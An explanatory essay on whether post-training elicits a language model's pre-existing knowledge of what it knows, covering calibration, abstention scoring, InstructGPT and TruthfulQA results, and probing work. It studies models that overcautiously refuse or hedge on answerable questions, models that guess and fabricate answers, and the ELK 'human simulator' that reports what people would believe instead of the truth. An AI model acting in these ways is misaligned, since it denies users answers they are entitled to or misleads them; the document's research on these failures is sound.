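# Whether RLHF and instruction tuning bring out a language model's existing sense of what it knows

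## What it means for a language model to know, to be calibrated and to abstain

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow requests. When a user asks for a fact the assistant lacks, it sometimes says it does not know and sometimes gives a fluent but false answer, called a hallucination. Researchers disagree about where the "I don't know" comes from. It may draw on some internal trace of which answers the model can get right, which existed before the further training, or it may be a way of replying that the training added.

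Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) throughout a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. The training objective includes nothing about the model itself. When "I don't know" appears in the text, it expresses the writer's ignorance, and the model learns to predict it where that writer would have used it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on models that decline to answer, found no research on this behaviour at the pretraining stage.

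Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on instructions paired with desired answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) commonly follows. People compare answers the model has written, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Researchers use the term elicitation when any of this training connects an ability or representation the model already has to its behaviour, rather than creating it.

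### Knowing, measured from behaviour

Researchers mostly define a model's knowledge by what the model does. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this in *Alignment for Honesty*. Most developers do not disclose their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained a given fact. And a model that has fitted its training text perfectly may still fail to use a fact from it when a question requires it. They therefore sample several answers to each question and call the share that are correct the model's expected accuracy. The model counts as knowing the answer if that share reaches a threshold τ.

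Suppose a model, asked ten times for the year in which a certain bridge opened, gives the right year six times. Whether it counts as knowing the year depends on the threshold τ. It does at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.7. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold at 1.0, so even one wrong answer in ten makes a question count as unknown.

Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that gives the right year 60% of the time on average has about a 38% chance of getting at least seven of ten right and passing the 0.7 test by luck. A model that is right 95% of the time will fail the all-ten test in about 40% of batches. Labels of "known" or "unknown" near the threshold are therefore partly noise, which matters when developers use them as training data.

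Grading can also introduce errors. Cheng and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. On part of TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, this method agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer may fail to match only because the reference list is missing a valid answer. The same paper warns against using agreement among repeated answers as a substitute for correctness, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

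Whether a model knows something, in the behavioural sense, also depends on how the question is asked. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o twenty times on a set of multiple-choice questions, shuffling the order of the options, and found that its accuracy varied systematically with the order.

Measuring it also requires an answer key. A knowledge signal is any quantity in the model's outputs or activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) that predicts, without the key, whether the model's answer will be correct.

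### Calibration

The most familiar knowledge signal is confidence, a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer. Researchers derive it from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer, or they ask the model how sure it is and record the number it states. The two methods can give different numbers for the same answer.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are correct. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days.

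The usual summary number is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Here is the calculation for 100 questions, with invented numbers.

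| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 0.66 | | ECE = 0.120 |

Average confidence over the whole set is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.66, a difference of 0.09. The ECE is larger because the model is overconfident in the top two rows and underconfident in the bottom one, and these errors do not cancel when the formula takes absolute differences.

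A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If this model reported 0.66 for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not show which 34 answers were wrong. Researchers therefore also report a measure of discrimination, usually AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Kumaran and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant, 4.1, before converting them to probabilities. This procedure, called temperature scaling, brings confidence closer to accuracy and leaves the ranking of the answers essentially unchanged. Afterwards the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. A model that needs such a large correction is badly overconfident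 in its raw output, but GPT-4o's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, so poor calibration does not prove that a model lacks information about which of its answers are right.

Good calibration does not make a model abstain. Imagine a base model that has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Whichever date it prints has a probability of 1/365, and over many such people it will be right about once in 365 times, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet it never abstains, and nearly every date it prints is wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that, even with error-free training text, a calibrated base model must get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the text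 appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A real model shows the opposite combination. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model, to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 50%, and added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The model declined 483 of 500 factual questions. Under other prompts, Moon had it answer anyway and then state how likely its answer was to be right. The stated probabilities were near the top of the scale, but only 32% of its answers to the 483 declined questions were correct. This 32% is the model's forced-answer accuracy, meaning its accuracy on questions it declined when it is made to answer them. About one in three of OLMo's abstentions therefore threw away a correct answer, and whether that is too many depends on how much harm a wrong answer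 would do.

### Abstaining, and when it pays

Wen and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer a query, and they distinguish three reasons for it. The query may be ambiguous or its answer unknowable, the model may lack the knowledge, or answering may conflict with human values, as when someone asks for help hurting a person. Knowledge abstention means declining to give a substantive answer for lack of knowledge, and safety refusal means declining because the request is harmful.

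Refusing a harmful request and abstaining for lack of knowledge need to be judged by different standards. Yang and colleagues observe that people decide what counts as harmful, and the same list can serve for every model. What counts as unknown depends on the model, so a refusal that is right for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Yang and colleagues detect abstention partly by searching for phrases such as "I'm not able to", which assistants also use when they turn down a harmful request. A count of such phrases therefore measures knowledge abstention only if the questions are harmless.

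Now for the cost of errors. Let a grader give 1 point for a correct answer and r points for abstaining, with r below 1, and take away c points for an error. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, and abstaining earns r for certain. Answering pays when

p − (1 − p)c > r

p(1 + c) > r + c

p > (r + c) / (1 + c)

With r = 0 the threshold is c/(1 + c), so the model that gets the bridge's opening year right six times in ten should answer if c is below 1.5 and abstain if c is above it.

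| Cost of an error (c), with r = 0 | Answer only if p exceeds | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | abstain |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, which gives zero for both abstentions and errors, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Most benchmarks are scored this way. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations in their 2026 paper and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of products that look up documents before answering, used c = 4 to set a threshold of 0.8. It did not tell the systems about the penalty, so its scores reflect how they abstain by default.

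A grader can also reward abstention and leave errors at zero. With c = 0 the formula reduces to p > r, so a reward of 0.75 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3. The two schemes are equivalent because subtracting 0.75 from the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and an error (1, 0.75 and 0) and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. The rule is much older than language models. Moon credits it to C. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input.

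The choice of τ also implies a penalty for errors. Labeling a question "unknown" below τ = 0.75 and training a model to decline it treats a wrong answer as three times as bad as a correct answer is good. Taken literally, a threshold of 1.0 implies an infinite penalty.

The rule describes what a score-maximiser would do with p, but not whether a language model has a p or uses it. According to Moon, a model can follow the rule only if it can abstain, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt to four frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

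### Four claims inside "it knows that it doesn't know"

If an assistant declines to answer a question about a minor composer, the statement that it knows that it doesn't know the answer can mean four different things.

The most modest claim is that an observer can read a knowledge signal from the model. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and find that it predicts which answers will be wrong. The probe could do this without detecting anything about the model's own state. It could just detect that the composer's name is rare, since the model tends to do worse on questions about rare names.

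A stronger claim is that the model has a concept of its own knowing, meaning a representation that tracks whether this particular model knows, across subjects and wordings, and that can guide its behaviour. A sense of which questions are hard for models in general would not be enough. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B Instruct to abstain below stated thresholds and found that it was no better at choosing which questions to answer than a control trained on labels from a different model. Moon concluded that the model had learned a "difficulty prior" and not self-knowledge. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, however, the model's own labels worked slightly better than another model's.

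A further claim is that the representation affects whether the model answers, which doesn't follow from a probe being able to read it in the activations. Kumaran and colleagues tested this claim by steering Google's Gemma 3 27B, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations, on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence, so something along that direction does control the decision. It is harder to say what, because the researchers built the direction by contrasting questions on which the model strongly favoured its answer over abstaining with questions on which it did so weakly. A direction built this way could carry a general readiness to answer along with any estimate of being right.

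The last claim is that when a model says it doesn't know, its statement reflects the internal representation of what it knows. Behavioural evidence for this is easy to over-interpret. In the steering experiment, the model abstained by choosing option 5, but the prompt had warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, so choosing 5 was not a statement of ignorance even on its face. Explicit statements of ignorance are hard to interpret for a different reason. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to respond to questions it couldn't answer with a fixed reply beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". The researchers wrote this introspective-sounding reply, and the model would produce the same words whether it was drawing on a representation of its own knowledge or responding to how obscure the question looked.

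### Two explanations of a tuned model's "I don't know"

According to the elicitation account, the model formed a representation of what it knows during pretraining, as a by-product of learning to predict text. A fairly small amount of post-training then connected that representation to what the model says. The account is correct only if all four claims hold and the representation predates post-training.

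The rival account is consistent with probes finding a knowledge signal, even in the base model. On this account, post-training taught the model to decline when the prompt has certain features, such as a phrase that mentions abstaining, a restricted reply format or a name that looks obscure. Such a model would often decline the right questions, because it would get most obscure-looking questions wrong. The two accounts make different predictions when a question's appearance is a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer, as with an obscure-looking question that it can answer. They could also both be true of one model, which might decline for lack of knowledge under a plain prompt but decline almost everything once the prompt mentions abstention as a possible reply.

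## The argument that post-training can bring out a notion of knowing

A well-known case for the elicitation account comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who gave a talk in April 2023 on why chat assistants make things up. The Decoder, a technology news site, published a summary. In the same month the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote the argument out at greater length and added steps he thought Schulman had left unspoken. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, had derived its central part in December 2021. The argument needs four premises to reach the conclusion that post-training connects an existing notion of knowing to what a model says:

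1. Predicting text well requires a model to represent uncertainty.
2. A pretrained model therefore holds information about which questions it can answer.
3. Training that grades the model's own answers rewards it for using that information.
4. The rule "abstain when I do not know" is easier to learn than its rivals, so the model generalises it from few examples.

Schulman and Goldberg argue mostly for premise 3. Schulman also asserts a cautious version of premise 2, that language models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. Neither states premise 4, though they seem to hope it holds. Goldberg treats the risk that a model will say "I don't know" too often as an open research question, and that risk would be small if training were sure to produce the right rule.

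### What predicting text requires

During pretraining, the model's loss at each token is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If it gives "yes" 0.95 instead, the average loss rises to 0.93, because the loss is so large when the next word is "no". The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies, so a good predictor has to spread its probability across several tokens wherever the text is hard to predict. In that sense, premise 1 is hard to dispute.

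Premise 2 doesn't follow as easily. A model can be unsure of the next token because an answer it has can begin in many ways, or because it is predicting a careless writer who may well get the fact wrong. Information about what the model can answer would have to separate doubt about the fact from doubt about the wording and the writer. Minimizing the loss doesn't require this. If a model spreads its probability correctly over several possible years, an extra internal quantity that records how spread out the years are can't lower the loss any further. Such a quantity may form anyway, which is why researchers have looked for one in base models by sampling their answers and probing their activations.

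Pretraining text also reflects what its writers know, rather than what the model knows. A memoir contains the words "my grandmother's maiden name was", followed by a name that the writer certainly knows and the model almost certainly can't supply. On a forum, someone writes "no idea when that bridge opened", although the model was trained on an encyclopedia that gives the date. Predicting both passages requires a sense of who tends to know what. This concept of knowing may be quite rich, but it applies to people. If post-training brought it out unchanged, the assistant would abstain where the kind of person it imitates would be ignorant, and it would make up a maiden name for the grandmother because the memoir's writer would know it.

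A defender of the argument can reply that the model only needs some wordless internal trace of its own ignorance, and post-training can supply the words. The model then doesn't have to learn the meaning of "I don't know" from its own case. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend much more on post-training. Pretraining has already tied the phrase to the concept of what people know, so post-training has to attach it to the model's internal trace instead.

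### Why imitation teaches guessing

The case for grading a model's own answers begins with a problem in the alternative. In instruction tuning, a model learns to reproduce what a human demonstrator wrote, and the demonstrator's knowledge differs from the model's. Gao worked out the consequence. Let x be the demonstrator's response and h a fact that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. Since the model can't see h, the best it can do as an imitator is to average over the values h might have:

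P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability the model gives to each value of the missing fact, and P(x | h) is the probability of the response if that value is true. Drawing a value of h at random from P(h), then responding as the demonstrator would if that value were true, produces the same distribution of responses as the sum. A perfect imitator therefore behaves like someone who guesses the missing fact and then acts as if they had observed it.

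Suppose the model gives the bridge's true opening year, 1931, a probability of 0.6, and gives 1932 and 1933 probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Demonstrators who know the year all state it flatly, as in "It opened in 1931." When trained to imitate them, the model writes that sentence 60% of the time and an equally flat false one 40% of the time. It never writes "I'm not sure", because no demonstrator would have written that, whichever year was true. If one demonstrator in ten doesn't know the year and admits it, the model will copy that rate and write "I don't know" in a tenth of its replies, even for a bridge whose true opening year it gives a probability of 1.

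Gao worried most that the model fails this way without any sign that it is missing something the demonstrator knows. Developers could in principle put all of that knowledge in the prompt, but people leave a great deal implicit. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators will ask for information it doesn't need and then disregard what it knows, so that its decisions match theirs. The problem can arise even when the model and the demonstrator have the same facts. An agent that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates, for example, will use a calculator too rarely.

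Goldberg reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. He considers only factual questions that the model must answer from memory, not creative tasks or tasks where the user supplies a text to work from. If the model knows the demonstrated answer, training on it strengthens the habit of retrieving answers, as the developer wants. If the model doesn't know the answer, it may just memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but nearly useless. Or it may generalise, and learn to give plausible answers when it doesn't know the correct ones.

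Schulman made the same point by picturing the network as a graph of stored facts. In this picture, tuning teaches the model a function that reads facts out of the graph. Training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it to read out a fact it has stored. If its pretraining data didn't mention the film *Solo*, training it to name the spin-off about Han Solo teaches it to answer even when the fact isn't in the graph. Schulman expected the effect to be worse for small models that developers tune on ChatGPT's answers, since a small model stores fewer facts. Goldberg adds that such a model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the larger model declined them.

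Goldberg concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning because nobody knows what a model knows when writing its training examples. If he means that supervised training can't work, his conclusion is too strong. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues estimate what a model knows by sampling its answers and checking them, and a developer can write supervised examples to match. But Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, and checking sampled answers is a way of scoring them. His argument requires only that somebody compare the model's own answers with the truth at some stage.

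### Whether training adds the fact instead

Readers of Goldberg's essay objected in the comments that Schulman's account seems to assume tuning changes only how the model reads out stored facts, not the facts themselves. But developers often update all the weights, so training on the *Solo* example might store the fact, as pretraining would have, and the model would then be right to answer the next time. One commenter added that pretraining consists of such updates, and that everyone agrees it doesn't teach a model to make things up.

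That last point is doubtful. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated base model must get arbitrary facts wrong at a certain rate, and a base model that prints a random birthday is already guessing. The rest of the objection is stronger, but another commenter answered it well. A model trained on the populations of some countries, even with every weight updated, still won't learn the populations of the countries left out. It will only carry over the practice of replying with a number. Unlike populations or film titles, sums share a procedure, so a model that learns it from examples can get new sums right.

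So the objection and Goldberg's argument can both be correct about the same training run. The model may store the facts it sees and also become more likely to answer questions about facts it hasn't seen. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the model sees each example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with sixteen passes over about 13,000 demonstrations. After the first pass the model was overfitting, meaning that its predictions of demonstrations outside the training set were getting worse, yet further passes improved the ratings people gave its answers. This suggests that the model memorised a good deal alongside any general behaviour it learned. Researchers can measure the two effects separately by varying how many unfamiliar facts the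 tuning data contain.

### What grading can reward

Suppose a grader marks the model's own answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. These numbers are invented to illustrate how many points each policy can earn.

| Policy | Average score per question |
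|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.00 |
| Abstain on everything | 0.00 |
| Abstain on a random half | 0.00 |
| Answer only what the model usually gets right | 0.40 |
| Answer only what looks familiar, if looks match knowledge on 90% of questions in each half | 0.32 |

The fourth row supports premise 3. A model that has information about its own knowledge gets more reward by using it, and a policy that treats all questions alike gets none. Gao and Goldberg both rely on this incentive. Goldberg allows that a model may learn to bluff at first because some guesses succeed, but expects the bad scores for made-up answers to correct this in the long run. The last row gives the argument less support, because a model that goes by how familiar a question looks already gets four fifths of the available reward. Once it has learned to do so, it can gain only the remaining 0.08 per question by consulting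 its own knowledge.

Goldberg points out that grading also has a cold-start problem, because a grader can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it. Ouyang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for about 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response. A model that says "I don't know" once in a thousand responses would say it about 256 times in that many episodes. If it says so once in a million, the phrase will probably never appear, so training can't reinforce it.

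Goldberg's solution is to start with supervised examples in which the answer is "I don't know" and then use reinforcement learning. Schulman divided the work in the same way, with imitation teaching the model how to express uncertainty, question a premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning teaching it when to do so. The division is sensible, but it means that someone chooses the phrase and the questions it goes with before any grading begins. Goldberg notes that supervised training can easily teach the model a crude substitute for judging what it knows, such as never answering questions about people. Reinforcement learning then starts from whatever substitute the model has learned. OpenAI's method also penalizes moving away from the supervised model, and Gao observed that this kind of penalty applies to improvements in calibration as much as to any other change.

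Then there is the reward itself. Goldberg suggests a high score for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors. RLHF as OpenAI practised it doesn't supply such numbers. Labellers rank responses, and developers fit the reward model by minimising

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w and r_l are the rewards for the preferred and the rejected response, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 1 between two rewards then means a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher one. The difference reflects how consistently people prefer one response, which needn't match how much harm the worse one would do.

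Suppose every labeller ranks a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Those rankings are compatible with any reward for abstaining between the other two rewards. A model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the reward for abstaining, so the rankings leave that threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. Schulman acknowledged that a ranking-based reward doesn't convey how much better one answer is, and said that RLHF depends on human approval, which he described as "what's convincing, what sounds right". Labellers also lack the information to check some claims. Premise 3 is therefore sound for a grader who has an answer key and sets a sensible penalty, but much weaker for a reward model fitted to people's impressions.

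### The InstructGPT dispute

Another commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's published results point the other way. Ouyang and colleagues, including Schulman, tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and then applied RLHF, and labellers checked the outputs for made-up information. The model that had only the supervised stage made things up less often than the one that also had RLHF, the opposite of what we would expect if imitation teaches guessing and grading corrects it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT, the RLHF model. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues gives 21% for InstructGPT, which leaves the order the same.

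A third commenter replied that the chart behind the objection combines three model sizes. According to this commenter, when the results are split by size, the supervised model is ahead only at 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. Ouyang and colleagues confirm that they combined the sizes, and say they did so because of the size of their datasets. Their appendix charts the results for each size, but they don't discuss those charts. A small margin is hard to reconcile with the published rates, though. If those rates also combine the three sizes, with equal weight, and the supervised model leads only at the largest size, its lead there would have to be about 28 percentage points to produce the overall gap of 9.4.

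What the labellers measured matters more than the dispute over sizes. The rates cover only tasks such as summarising a passage or answering questions from it, where a response shouldn't contain anything absent from the supplied text. Goldberg excludes these tasks from his argument and says that supervised training works well on them, so he would expect a supervised model to stay close to its source text. The result counts against any general claim that RLHF makes models fabricate less, but it has little bearing on whether imitation teaches models to guess when they answer factual questions from memory.

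Ouyang and colleagues also report results by size on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions. The model has no source text to consult, so the test is closer to the one Goldberg has in mind. The table gives the percentage of answers that automatic graders judged both true and informative when only example questions and answers preceded the question in the prompt. For InstructGPT, unlike the "RLHF alone" model, OpenAI mixed some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

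| Parameters | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Both RLHF versions beat the supervised model at every size, though InstructGPT barely does so at the smallest. An answer can be true but uninformative, as "I have no comment" is. At 175 billion parameters, 24.4% of the supervised model's answers were true but uninformative, against 0.3% for the model trained with RLHF alone. The RLHF model therefore gained by giving more true, informative answers and hardly ever held back, which makes the result weaker support for Schulman than the overall scores suggest. Under a different prompt, which told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, its share of true but uninformative answers rose to 49.7%. TruthfulQA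 also measures resistance to popular myths more than gaps in knowledge, and a model may well have the right answer to a question about a myth and need only training to prefer it.

OpenAI didn't use the reward that the argument calls for, either. Labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. OpenAI also told them to reward epistemic humility, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is partly why the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Here human feedback seems to have taught the model a cautious manner that had little to do with what it could work out.

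### Several rules fit the same training

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Even if post-training has gone well and the model declines nearly all the training questions it can't answer, at least four rules could have produced this behavior.

| Rule the model may have learned | A question on which it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Abstain when I lack the answer | None, if the model applies it correctly |
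| Abstain when a labeller wouldn't know | A technical constant that few people remember and the model has read many times |
| Abstain when the question looks obscure | The river that runs through a tiny village, when the model has memorised the village's encyclopedia entry |
| Abstain when the wording or topic resembles the training examples | An easy question in the same format |

Generalising from few examples is an attractive feature of the elicitation account, but it is hard to rule out the wrong rules with so few. Suppose the obscurity rule agrees with the model's own knowledge on 98% of the questions a developer might pick. Fifty randomly chosen examples then have a 36% chance of containing no disagreement. Even a single disagreement may be weak evidence against the obscurity rule, because labels made from a handful of sampled answers are partly noise.

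Goldberg uses an argument from learning theory to explain why grading gives some help here. A teacher who only shows examples can leave out the ones that separate a right rule from a wrong one, and the learner has no way to notice. A learner whose own answers are graded can find out that its rule is wrong, but only if the prompts include questions on which the rules disagree and the grader can tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one.

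The same difficulty is central to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote for the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, for instance in a vault that holds a diamond. Someone could tamper with the cameras so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. The predictor may contain the information that the diamond is gone, so the researchers want a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what really happened. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for a person to judge.

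Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state contains, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers agree whenever the person's judgement is correct, which includes all the training cases, and differ when the footage misleads people. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post about the report, applies the example to a language model. If a questioner rewards only correct answers and never misjudges them, training doesn't favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes.

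An assistant that abstains when it doesn't know the answer resembles the direct translator, and one that abstains when a labeller wouldn't know the answer resembles the human simulator. If labellers write "I don't know" on the questions that stump them, the simulator fits the training data better. Unlike the vault, trivia questions have an answer key, so a developer who grades against it can catch a model that merely reproduces what labellers know. The developer loses much of that advantage by using a reward model fitted to labellers' rankings instead.

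Premise 4 could still be true if the right rule is simpler, but the usual argument that it is simpler may not be enough. The argument is that the model already represents what it knows, so post-training has only a short connection to make. But a language model very likely also represents how rare a name is, what topic a question belongs to and what people of a certain kind tend to know, since all of these help it predict text. The connection from any of them to "I don't know" could be just as short. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals for solving the reporter problem, discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

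One proposal in that review was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simulator might otherwise ignore that state. The review's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible. Its answers would depend on the state without reporting any of it. An assistant's abstentions could likewise change whenever its activations change and still reflect only how obscure the question looks.

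## Whether pretrained models carry information about what they know

Post-training can bring out a model's sense of what it knows only if the base model already holds information about which questions it can answer. Researchers have found signals that predict whether a base model will answer correctly, both by comparing its probabilities with its accuracy and by training probes on its activations. It is harder to show that these signals reflect the model's own knowledge. Models tend to be right about famous subjects and easy questions, so the signals could instead reflect how famous the subject is or how easy the question is.

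### Judging a proposed answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known early test. The researchers gave base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The biggest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. Calibration improved with model size, and also when the prompt included a few questions with their answers (few-shot prompting).

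The letters matter because an answer can be worded in many ways. A model that is confident the first US president was Washington may still divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", but it can put nearly all of it on "(B)". The format also makes the task easier, because the model only has to compare the listed options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and adding twenty examples to the prompt didn't help. This is a bad sign for abstention, because choosing "none of the above" requires judging that every listed answer is wrong, not just which is best.

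The researchers then had the model answer a question, pasted its answer into a new prompt, and asked the model whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They call the probability the model gives to "(A)" P(True). This method doesn't change the model's weights, so any ability it reveals must come from pretraining and the prompt.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved AUROC much less, which suggests that the model could already rank its answers fairly well and mainly learned which probabilities to assign them. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. This held across a mix of trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematics and programming.

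Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers. But a list in which "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice and three other presidents appear once each is written evidence of the model's uncertainty, which the model could use without using any internal information about what it knows.

P(True) also isn't quite a measure of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues point out that it concerns a fact about the world, whether a given answer is correct, and that the model cannot tell its own words from somebody else's. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to judge than answers from larger ones. A teacher doesn't need to know the limits of their own knowledge to mark a pupil's answers, and P(True) may measure a similar ability.

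### Predicting success from the question

The other measure in the Anthropic study is P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates before proposing one. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1, so that answers were drawn in proportion to the model's own probabilities. If 20 answers were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data. They then added a new output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label from the last token of the question. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency of "I know" labels, which is 2/3 for this question.

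On trivia questions outside the training set, P(IK) was very well calibrated. To compute AUROC, the researchers counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right (τ = 0.5). The table gives AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of task together.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds of task |
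|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (fill in the last word of a story passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The first column shows some transfer, but it is uneven. The arithmetic score is the most impressive, but the problems ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, so a model that had learned only that problems with bigger numbers are harder would rank many of them correctly. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model almost always gave low probabilities. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5.

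If an assistant declines to answer whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold, its confidence scores on new tasks must be close to its actual chance of being right, as well as ranking questions in the right order. With a threshold of 0.5, the model tested on LAMBADA would have declined nearly every passage, including those it could complete.

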